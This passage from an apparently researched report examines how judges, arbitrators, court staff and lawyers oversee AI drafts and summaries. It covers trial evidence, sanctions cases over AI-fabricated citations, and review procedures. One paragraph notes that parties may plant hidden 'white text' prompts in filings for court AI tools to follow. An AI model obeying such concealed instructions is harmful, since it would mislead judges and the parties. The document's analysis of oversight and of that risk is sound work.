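Something else may also explain part of the gain. Volunteers were randomly assigned to groups, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. Districts with many keen volunteers might have sped up anyway, in a year when the number of cases closed nationwide rose by 50%. The researchers checked that more and less exposed districts looked alike beforehand, which reduces this worry without removing it. The paper's summary statistics also give the share of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The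 paper doesn't explain this. The mistake may be confined to that table, but the 6.3% figure depends on the same variable.

Even before the experiment, the average judge decided about 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or a little over half an hour per case. Many cases end without a full judgment, which leaves more time for those that need one. But judges who must verify every AI output have to do it within these hours, and if the number of cases rises by a third, they have less time for each one.

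### Why appeal rates are weak evidence of judicial control

Faster decisions could be worse ones, so the researchers looked at appeals. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. Greater exposure to JudgeGPT was associated with slightly fewer appeals, a fall of less than 1% at the median. This result is only marginally significant, and it is no longer significant after the stricter corrections for testing several outcomes at once. At most, it suggests that AI assistance did not cause a large increase in appeals.

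The appeal rate is weak evidence of whether the judges decided the cases themselves. The losing party chooses whether to appeal, usually by weighing the cost against the chance of winning, and sees only the judgment, not how the judge reached it. If the AI's draft was sound, an appeal would be pointless even if the judge never read the file. If the draft was wrong but fluent, the losing party might be less inclined to appeal than after a correct but clumsily written judgment.

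The appeal rate would barely rise even if trained judges signed some decisions without reading them. Suppose they signed 5% of their decisions unread, and losing parties appealed those decisions 50% more often than others. In a district where a fifth of the judges were trained, the appeal rate would rise from 19.4 to about 19.5 per 1,000. A small improvement in the remaining judgments would hide that increase.

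The appeals in the data also stayed within the trial courts, where a different judge heard them. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet study appeals to the High Courts or count how many decisions were reversed, because such cases take years. Reversals would be better evidence of legal errors, but they would not show who had done the reasoning.

To measure writing quality, GPT-5-mini compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training, without being told which came first. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The sample was small (259 judges), and the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The judges also submitted the judgments themselves as part of the course, so they may have picked their best work.

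Two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the pairs. They agreed with GPT's choice 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so GPT's choices are roughly as good a guide as a lawyer's. But GPT and the lawyers judged only the text, and a language model can write a clear statement of facts and orderly reasoning for a judge who hasn't thought about the case, just as it can write a convincing justification for a grade.

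A court could test whether its judges remain in charge by planting errors in draft orders for closed cases and counting how many the judges notice. A law faculty could do the same with proposed grades. The JudgeGPT experiment shows that training changes how judges use AI and that output probably rose. It did not plant errors, and it does not show how often judges corrected the tool when it was wrong.

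### When a judge's own order contains AI errors

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed that they contained invented quotations or misdescribed the case. The judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's rules. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order. Both drafts were issued before the usual checks.

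Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft independently, and his staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The two remedies resemble the Gujarat and English designs, but both failures happened because neither the ban in Neals's office nor the review in Wingate's made it impossible for an unchecked draft to reach the public record. In Baum and Laux's terms, the judge's approval was supposed to be a gate, but drafts could bypass it. A filing system that rejects an order until someone has ticked off each citation would prevent that, although it could not verify that the person had read the cases.

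Printed copies of the cited cases are a good defence against fabricated citations, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. They are less help in catching a real case that the draft misreads, and no help in finding a relevant case that it omits.

Officials who decide cases outside the courts make the same mistakes. In August 2026 the Gujarat High Court dealt with a tax officer who admitted using AI to draft an order that relied on non-existent and irrelevant judgments. According to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026), the court ordered the state's tax authorities to follow new instructions on using AI in orders and warned that violating them would be contempt of court.

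A court can also adopt AI errors without using AI. US judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce ruling that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order and the trial judge had signed it. Requiring someone in the judge's office to look up every citation, whoever wrote the draft, would have prevented this, whereas restricting which tools judges may use would not.

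The problem will grow as more parties use AI. Carr told the parliamentary committee that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest than unaided ones. This helps those litigants, but it also makes a weak argument harder to recognise by its style. Parties may even try to give instructions directly to the court's software. The High Court of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), its policy for judges and staff, has a section on "white text" and hidden prompts, which are instructions that a person reading the page can't see but an AI tool may follow. A judge who reads only an AI summary of such a document would have little chance of noticing the hidden text.

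### When AI writes the decision first

Arbitration has gone further than the courts in using AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. Both parties must agree to use it. The system organises the claims and evidence, and the parties can check whether it has represented their positions correctly. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

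The order of these steps matters more than the label "human in the loop". The arbitrator sees a complete answer before deciding, instead of first reaching a conclusion from the documents and then asking for help in writing it up. This creates the same risk of anchoring as showing a professor a proposed grade before they read the exam script, and a reasoned award is probably more persuasive than a bare number.

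Letting the parties check the system's account of the case is a sensible protection that courts could copy. A reader who hasn't seen the documents can't spot what an AI summary omits. The parties have seen them, know the dispute better than anyone, and have every reason to object if the summary leaves out their best evidence. But they can correct only the description of the dispute. The arbitrator must still judge whether the contractor's delay excused the owner's refusal to pay, with the draft's answer in view.

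US courts have faced a similar question about findings drafted by lawyers. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised trial judges who copy the winning side's proposed findings word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's own. In such cases, however, the judge has usually heard the witnesses and announced a result before the lawyer starts writing, whereas an AI award is drafted before a human has decided.

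AI-assisted arbitration is easier to defend when the parties consent to it. Two companies that want a cheap, quick answer to an invoice dispute can reasonably choose it, while a defendant in a bail hearing can't choose the judge or the judge's tools. In return, the parties to an arbitration accept that US courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, and generally not for an ordinary mistake of law or fact, so the human arbitrator's review is close to the last chance to catch an error.

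As with grading, the safest change would be to have the arbitrator read the main documents and record a provisional outcome before opening the AI's draft. This would also show how often the arbitrator's result differed from the AI's and which result was kept, neither of which can be learned from appeal rates or signatures.

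## Do cited passages help reviewers check AI findings in case files?

Citations are meant to help reviewers check an AI system's findings against a long case file more quickly. The system links each finding to a quotation or table in the file, and the reviewer opens that page to check it. In the most relevant trial so far, law students with such a tool checked debt claims faster and more accurately than students without it. But most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, and a citation can't show a reviewer what the system left out.

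### Three checks on a cited passage

Suppose a company that buys unpaid debts sues a credit card customer in California, where it must sue within four years of the last payment. An AI tool reports that the company sued in time and cites a line in an account statement that records a payment three years before the suit.

The cited line first has to exist in the file. Software can check this by searching for the quoted words, much as Nagl proposes for exam scripts. Next, the line has to mean what the tool says it means. It might record a payment that bounced, or belong to another account, and a person can often settle this in seconds by opening the page. Finally, the line has to satisfy the legal requirement. California requires evidence of the date in a sworn declaration, so a genuine account statement that the tool has read correctly may still not be enough. The reviewer has to know the law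 to see this, and may need to read other pages.

### How the Default Assistant works

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases to its staff each year. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases there respond, so usually nobody but the court looks for mistakes in the plaintiff's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each case. The average file has about 55 pages, and the attorneys have to check more than a dozen requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each.

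The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim brought too late. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the plaintiff should have corrected its papers first.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, explains how the team's Default Assistant looks for such defects. It converts the file to text and, for each point it checks, retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, picks out quotations and tables that bear on the point. A program then searches the file for each passage, discards any it can't find and replaces the rest with text copied from the original. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining passages. The reviewer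 can open each passage on its original page.

Selecting the evidence first makes it harder for the model to invent support for its conclusion. Worledge and colleagues also cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while checkable evidence reduced this over-reliance.

### What changed for the law students

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review files with or without the tool. Both groups had 80 minutes of training and used the same checklist. Each student then had up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases, and any requirement left unfinished counted as satisfied.

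With the tool, average accuracy on a requirement rose from about 88% to about 93%, a relative gain of 5.6%, and the average time per requirement fell by 12.6 seconds, or 25.9%. In the later version of the paper, the gain in accuracy is 6.0%.

The gains were largest where students had to search several pages for a date or a figure. Errors fell by 47% on the date of the last payment and by 53% on the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt. The table uses the earlier version's results and leaves out two requirements that had only one defect between them. Its defect counts are derived from the published detection rates.

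| Requirement | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Tool alone | Defects found without the tool | Defects found with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and four-year limit | 78% | 88% | 86% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Balance when written off | 86% | 94% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 89% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
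| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 90% | 93% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Across all seven requirements, students found 81 of 105 defects without the tool and 87 with it. The published figures imply that false alarms, in which a student marked a requirement as unmet when the filing met it, fell from about 150 to about 85. Fewer false alarms therefore accounted for roughly 90% of the reduction in errors.

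The unchanged 90% accuracy in the last row of the table hides a change that matters to debtors. Students with the tool found 7 more requests that went beyond the complaint, for example by asking for too much money, but they also raised about 6 more false alarms, which cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

A false alarm delays a company with a valid claim, while a missed defect can cost a debtor part of their wages. The Los Angeles court's problem is missed defects. In a random sample of 100 requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although 6 had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students were much more willing to reject filings, so the trial mostly measured help in avoiding false alarms, which the court rarely raises. Worledge and colleagues suggest that court staff might improve more than the students did at catching defects. Their planned year-long study at the court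 could test this.

The tool may not save the court any time. The students' averages work out to about 4.2 minutes for seven requirements with the tool, while the court's attorneys already take four minutes without it. The students were new to the work, so experienced staff might be quicker.

### What happened when the tool was wrong

On average, the tool alone was about as accurate as the students who used it. The earlier version of the paper doesn't report separate results for cases in which the tool was wrong, so its averages don't show how many of the tool's mistakes the students caught. They caught only about 8% if they never changed a correct recommendation, but about 70% if they wrongly changed 5% of the correct ones. The later version adds an analysis of over-reliance, which should matter more to a court than average accuracy.

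The trial also compared the whole tool with no tool. No group saw the recommendations without the citations, so the students' gains can't show how much the citations contributed.

Some of the errors in the trial may be errors in the answer key, which used the majority view of three law students for each requirement. Before that vote, the students' labels for the last payment date agreed only 88% of the time, according to the later version.

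### Why benefit examiners liked a tool that did not help them

A US trial in another kind of casework had a less encouraging result. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, run with Colorado's labour department, whose examiners decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. When the worker and the employer disagree about why a job ended, the examiner sends them follow-up questions. The researchers' tool, built on the small open model LLaMA-3 8B, suggested topics and drafted questions for the examiner to edit. It did not cite passages as evidence for a finding.

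Eight examiners worked on past claims, using the tool every other week. Six senior staff then compared the resulting sets of questions without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

All eight examiners found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only 4 seconds per claim, which is not statistically significant, and the senior staff showed no significant preference for the questions written with its help. On easy claims, the tool quickly confirmed there was little to ask. On complex ones, the examiners saved time on drafting but spent it editing the draft. Only half thought the tool saved time, so the others must have valued it for other reasons, such as having a draft to start from.

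The tool would have looked like a success if Magesh and colleagues had only surveyed its users and compared its output with old files. The senior staff preferred the model's unedited questions to the department's original ones in 54% of 90 comparisons and the original ones in 31%, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level. But they also preferred the questions examiners wrote without the tool to the original ones, by 56% to 26%.

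Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the examiners' strong performance without AI. The department had chosen the participants, who may have been more skilled than the average examiner. They also worked without the pressure of a backlog and had the relevant information on one screen. And people may take more care when they know researchers are studying them. All of these would leave less room for the tool to improve performance, so it might help more in an overworked office.

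Magesh and colleagues also think the tool could help less experienced examiners. Two participants said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and they wrote better questions with it. But the researchers grouped people by their survey answers, not by experience, and two people are too few to generalize from.

The examiners used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. Senior staff preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of automation bias, but an examiner could improve every question in a draft without noticing that none covers the worker's safety complaint. The trial did not include deliberate gaps of this kind to test whether examiners would find them.

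### Highlights worked better than one-sentence summaries

The form of AI help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 US law students answer questions about three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. They collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Students saw the plain text, a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, or both the summary and the highlighting. The highlighting shaded the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

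Highlighting alone cut the average time by 30%, from about 22 minutes to under 16. The summary alone made no difference. Students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone, though that difference was not significant at the 5% level. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

The result provides little evidence about longer summaries, because one sentence about a claim of race discrimination can't answer detailed questions about the facts. It is also unclear why highlighting worked, since students with highlighting were no more accurate when it covered the answer. A parallel study by the same team found that students with highlighting divided their time between the parts of the document much as other students did. This eases the worry, at least on this task, that highlights draw readers away from the rest of the document.

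However, Nielsen and colleagues chose complaints only from the 58, out of 100 available, whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged ready to publish. The experiment therefore doesn't show what readers do when an AI summary misrepresents the document.

### Why the three studies disagree

| | Worledge and colleagues | Magesh and colleagues | Nielsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check requirements in a debt file | Write follow-up questions | Answer questions about a complaint |
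| Participants | 66 law students | 8 working examiners | 206 law students |
| AI help | Recommendations with citations | Topics and draft questions | Highlighting, a summary or both |
| Comparison | Trained students without the tool | The same examiners without the tool | Students without AI |
| Time | 25.9% less per requirement | No significant change | 30% less with highlighting alone |
| Quality | 5.6% more accurate | No significant change | No significant change |

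The most likely reason is the type of task. An examiner can confirm a date or a balance on a marked page faster than they can find it in the file. But no passage can confirm that a question is the best one to ask an employer, so the examiner still has to think that claim through. In legal work, citations should therefore help more with checking whether a contract contains a clause than with deciding which argument to make.

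Experience may also have played a part, since the examiners already knew what to ask and the law students were learning a new task. Highlighting could have saved time without improving accuracy because Nielsen and colleagues set no time limit. They think their students kept looking until they found the answer.

The studies differ in all these respects and in the AI models they used, so comparing them can't prove which difference mattered most. A better test would give reviewers the same files and the same recommendations, with citations for only half of them, and make some of the recommendations wrong.

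### What citations cannot reveal

A citation helps a reviewer check what the system found, but if the Default Assistant reports that a sworn declaration is missing, there may be no passage to open, and the reviewer has to search the file. A positive finding can also be wrong even when every citation is genuine, because the model receives only the few pages that the search step retrieved for each point, and another page might contradict them. Worledge and colleagues report that the search rarely missed relevant pages, but they report this only for the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

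Omissions are a larger problem in free-form summaries. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 language models' summaries of the files of 100 US civil rights cases with summaries by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%, so it missed almost half of what the experts had included. Ten of the 12 models had a recall at least 10 percentage points below their precision. They often left out settlements and related cases, and the best model did worse on longer files. Newer models may omit less, and any summary has to leave something out, but omitting a settlement seriously misleads the reader about the case.

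Citing a source for every sentence of such a summary would not help the reader notice the missing settlement. A fixed list of questions might help, because a blank beside "Settlement" at least prompts someone to look. When Dou and colleagues had models read the documents in parts and fill in a checklist, recall was 28 percentage points higher on average than in the leading models' summaries.

British asylum officials used AI summaries of applicants' interviews in pilots between May and December 2024. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, found that the summaries could save 23 minutes per case. The summaries did not include references to the transcript, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's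 *Asylum*. The Home Office says the tool did not appear to affect the quality of decisions. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the pilots couldn't show whether decision-makers would have noticed the faults themselves.

In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing critical of the tool, Alsherif and Deen (2026) write that the Home Office is using it in casework and that it runs on GPT-4o. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister says that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. If they do, the summary can save time only on tasks such as taking notes or finding a passage again. Decision-makers who save time by skipping parts of the transcript won't know what the summary has left out.

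The person whose case it is may be the best at noticing omissions. An asylum applicant could read the summary of their interview and point out a threat it left out, just as the parties to an AI-assisted arbitration can correct the system's account of their dispute. This would not work for most default judgments, because the defendant has never appeared. For those, the court could have someone read a random sample of files in full, including files in which the tool found nothing wrong. It could also plant test files in which a genuine quotation supports the tool's finding but another page contradicts it, to see how many reviewers read beyond the highlighted line.

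## How can lawyers keep their own judgment in work that AI drafts?

An AI-drafted brief usually cites a case for each point of law, so a lawyer can check it by reading those cases. Courts expect this check because the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for everything in it. But reading the cases takes time, and judging them takes a skill that lawyers have traditionally learned by doing their own research and drafting.

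### Whoever signs answers for the content

The American Bar Association's advisory Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers may use AI for drafting, but they may not hand over tasks that call for their professional judgment. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read the rest. Court papers need more care, and the lawyer must check their citations and arguments before filing. The law firm Duane Morris points out in its article *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) that none of these duties passes to the software provider.

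In the leading English judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In a housing dispute, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In a claim against a bank, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they must check a trainee's work.

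### What nobody read in *LNU v. Blanche*

A firm can still file invented cases even if it bans AI and tells its staff to check their citations. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes how this happened at Sethi Law Group, an immigration firm in California.

The firm employed unlicensed law graduates, who found the authorities and wrote the legal arguments for each brief, while an attorney prepared the statement of facts. Mike Sethi signed the briefs in this asylum case, and William Rounds argued it in court. Both lawyers said they did not normally check the citations when they reviewed a draft, so the only person expected to read the cases was the graduate who had cited them.

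The opening brief cited two cases that did not exist and attributed quotations to two real opinions that did not contain them. The reply brief cited a real case about a late motion to reopen as if it dealt with translation errors and a witness's credibility. In their answer, the government's lawyers did not flag the fabricated citations.

Rounds noticed the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to replace them with real cases with similar names, and called the originals typographical errors. Neither replacement supported the point it was cited for. At the hearing Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that the person who drafted the briefs might have. He and Sethi later accepted that the drafter probably had used it.

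The court ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. For two years, every filing from the firm must state whether anyone used AI and certify that the signing lawyer has reviewed it. The court said the penalty might have been lighter if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

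The court said that using AI for research or drafting broke no rule. Sethi's violation was signing and filing the briefs, and it would have been the same if a person had invented the cases. The lawyer who files a document must read every authority it cites to check that the authority is real and accurately described. This duty applies only to court filings, but it is stricter than the ABA's opinion, which lets the amount of checking vary.

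The Ninth Circuit thinks misreadings of real cases may be more dangerous than invented cases, because nobody can spot them without reading the source. It cites tests from 2024 in which AI research tools from Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. The tools have changed since then, and the court accepts that the rates may have fallen.

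Sethi's clients won their appeal anyway. A good result for the client is therefore poor evidence that a lawyer checked the brief.

### Why a second AI tool does not count as review

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, listed 21 errors in a reply brief that only one lawyer, Heather Hersh, had signed. Sixteen were fabricated quotations, and the other five were serious misstatements of law or fact. None was a nonexistent case, so confirming that every case existed would not have saved her.

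Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the judges asked again, she named six sources. Four were free databases, which the judges searched without finding the quotations. The other two were generative AI products. She then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe her and fined her $2,500. It said, as the Ninth Circuit did four months later, that a frank answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty.

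In 2024, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output. It decided that existing duties were enough. A certificate may prompt a busy lawyer to check, but a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can also sign a certificate without checking the AI's output.

In July 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office, which disciplines the people who practise before it, dealt with a practitioner whose chart on the meaning of a patent's terms contained fabricated citations. The practitioner's defence was that they had asked another AI tool to check the chart. The office rejected this defence outright, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Prompt* (2026).

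A second AI tool can find errors. If the first makes 20 and the second catches 70% of them, 6 remain. But both tools may misread an opinion in the same way, and the second may even confirm something the first made up. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, an article by a consultant who trains lawyers, reports that Google's AI search summaries sometimes describe a nonexistent case based only on its citation. A lawyer who asks such a tool whether the case is real could become more confident that it is. Even with a perfect second tool, a lawyer who hadn't read the case couldn't answer a judge's question about it, so the tool can supplement the lawyer's reading but not replace it.

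### What the number of sanctions leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions on AI-fabricated material. On 18 February 2026 it listed 239 US cases involving lawyers, according to Elrod, who wrote that the problem was getting worse. The figure excludes cases involving judges and people who represent themselves, and it will have risen since.

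The database shows that review keeps failing, but not how often it succeeds. The 239 failures would be about 1 in 420 if lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents over the period, and about 1 in 4,200 if they had filed a million. Nobody knows the total, because lawyers who use AI and check it properly rarely have reason to tell the court. Part of the rise may come from more lawyers using AI and more judges looking for its mistakes.

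The 239 cases also include only those that someone noticed. Opposing lawyers can miss invented cases, as they did with both in *LNU*. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees that Steptoe describes, both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case. A misread case is harder to catch than an invented one and may just look like a weak argument, so the database probably undercounts misread cases. To estimate how often review works, a court could check every citation in a random sample of filings, as lawyers do with samples in document review.

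### Checking a draft in five steps

A lawyer can check each authority in an AI draft in the order below. The cheapest checks come first.

| What to establish | What software can do | What the lawyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Look up the citation in a legal database | Open the case and confirm that it is the one the draft describes |
| The quotation is exact | Compare the words with the opinion | Read the surrounding text to see whose view it is |
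| It supports the proposition | Suggest the relevant passage | Read the case and decide |
| It is still good law | List later decisions that overrule or criticise it | Decide whether they affect this point |
| No contrary authority is missing | Search for cases on the question | Run a separate search and judge what it finds |

Software does the first check, whether a cited case exists, well if it searches a database of real decisions instead of generating an answer. If a case doesn't exist, the lawyer should research that point from the beginning. Looking for a real case with a similar name, as Sethi and Rounds did, only replaces a false citation with an irrelevant one.

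Software can also check quotations word for word against the cited case. One quotation in *LNU* was genuine but came from a different case, which a simple text search would have revealed. But an exact quotation can mislead if it comes from a dissent or from the court's summary of the losing side's argument. One common error of AI research tools, according to the Ninth Circuit, is presenting a rejected argument as the court's holding.

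A lawyer can tell whether a case supports a proposition only by reading the case. According to Hersh's brief, an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld one. A tool might flag that contradiction, but many mismatches are less clear. A case about a written contract may or may not support an argument about an oral one, and the lawyer has to be able to defend the comparison.

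Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. A case with a warning may still be good law on the relevant point, because the later court may have rejected only a different part of the decision.

Missing authority is the hardest problem to detect because the draft contains no citation to check. US lawyers must tell the court about directly adverse decisions that bind it if the other side has not. The lawyer should therefore search afresh, starting from the legal question, preferably before reading the draft, because the cases in it will influence which search terms the lawyer uses and which lines of argument the lawyer ignores.

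Lawyers need to check the facts too. Hersh's brief said that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, although it had. A lawyer would find that mistake by checking the case file, not by searching a legal database.

Nobody appears to have measured how long the whole procedure takes, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose a lawyer working without AI spends 5 hours finding authorities, 7 reading them and 8 writing. AI produces a draft in minutes, but the lawyer still has to spend 7 hours reading the authorities, 3 searching for missing ones and 3 revising the draft. The total falls from 20 hours to 13. Skipping the reading would save another 7 hours, doubling the time saved, which helps explain why lawyers are tempted to skip it.

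AI may not save time on difficult work. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, says that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than writing it directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers. Its author, who helped to run a trial of newer legal AI tools, adds that the evidence is now turning in AI's favour.

### The Minnesota trial

A lawyer who sees an AI summary first might understand the sources less well, even after reading all of them. Four professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year law students took part in autumn 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a leading model at the time but no longer is.

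The students worked on an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property. The professors randomly assigned them to use AI either from the start or only as a final editor.

| Task | Time limit | AI from the outset | AI as final editor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo on the law from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
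| Apply the law to a client's problem, using their own first memo | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

Students with AI did 50% to 70% better on the first task and finished sooner, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. In an earlier trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

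After losing the tool, the early AI users wrote better memos on the client's problem, and their comprehension did not suffer, although the professors had predicted that they would fall behind. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that the advantage disappears when the analysis accounts for how well students did on the first task. He concludes that AI helped them understand the law and that this understanding carried over.

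Part of the advantage may simply come from better notes. Students had their first memo beside them when they advised the client, and the memos written with AI were better, so the students who used AI could have given better advice without understanding more. Schwarcz's analysis also fits this explanation, because it shows that a good first memo led to a good second one but not why. The multiple-choice test is a cleaner measure of understanding, since students took it without the sources or AI, but six questions can't measure small differences well.

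One reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources. Someone who appears to be Schwarcz replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages and that these students used about 69 minutes on average, but acknowledged that some would have done better with more time. Lawyers work to deadlines too, but the trial's results may apply less to projects in which they have days to read.

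In the final task, AI improved the weaker memos and often made the strongest ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer. That is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern because law graders are inconsistent. Some memos score high partly by luck and tend to score lower the next time. If the graders were as reliable as the single professor in the 1968 study (.58), a memo scored 10 points above average would be expected to score only 5.8 points above average if regraded unchanged. Every student revised with AI, so the trial has no comparison group to show how scores would have changed without it.

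### When to bring AI in

The trial supports early use of AI under fairly strict conditions. The professors supplied all the sources, so Gemini did not have to find any. They told students to read the sources, check the AI's answer and ask it about anything unclear. This is quite different from a lawyer asking an AI system to research a question and trusting the answer. The trial also doesn't show whether early users would notice a missing case, because the exercise included only the five sources supplied.

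Professors and arbitrators should reach their own view before seeing the AI's. A professor's independent grade is valuable in itself, and a proposed grade can distort it. A junior lawyer who knows nothing about an area of law has no view yet to distort, and a sound summary can make the cases easier to follow. But the lawyer needs independent judgment when deciding how the law applies to the client. The students wrote their application of the law without AI, which is a good model for practice.

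A sensible sequence is for the lawyer to write down the question and the important facts, then use AI to survey the law. The lawyer then reads the sources, which takes longest, and works out the client's position without AI. If AI edits the result, the lawyer should see every change marked and reject any that alters the meaning. The Legal 500 article calls a similar arrangement the "AI sandwich", in which a person frames the task and decides at the end.

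The professors also advise against using AI when tired or under a tight deadline, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Lawyers most want to use it at those times. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that Jason Greaves, a law firm partner, blamed "tight time constraints" for using Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion that contained invented quotations. AI can't help a lawyer meet a deadline that leaves no time to check the draft, so the lawyer should ask for an extension or file something shorter.

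### Will lawyers lose the skill to check?

In September 2026 Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, raised the concern that heavy reliance on AI could keep young lawyers from learning their craft and eventually hurt clients, according to Duane Morris. In *Hill v. Foundation Media*, he had asked the winning side's lawyers whether AI had produced doubtful quotations and a citation in their brief. He imposed no sanctions but called the episode a "wakeup call". He suggested having a person write the first draft as one safeguard, and cautioned clients against demanding AI-assisted briefs just to save money. His remarks are advice, not a rule, and do not bind other courts.

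Duane Morris describes a circular risk in which firms rely on lawyers to catch convincing errors while taking away the work that would teach them how. Better AI might not solve this problem. Suppose AI drafts are wrong on 10 points in 100 and experienced lawyers catch 60% of the errors, leaving 4. If later drafts are wrong on 5 points in 100 but newer lawyers catch 20% of the errors, 4 still remain.

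Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that lawyers develop good instincts by "getting the reps in", and that young lawyers may miss the skills that come from reading many cases and statutes. But some traditional junior work, such as putting 200 citations into the right format, may teach a lawyer far less than reading 20 cases on one question.

The Minnesota trial is evidence against the worry that using AI on a task immediately weakens a person's grasp of it. But it lasted only about three hours, which is too short to measure the effects of using AI every day for years, and the students already had at least a year of legal training. Schwarcz himself considers long-term loss of skill a big risk, though there is still no data on it, and he is wary of letting first-year students use AI too early.

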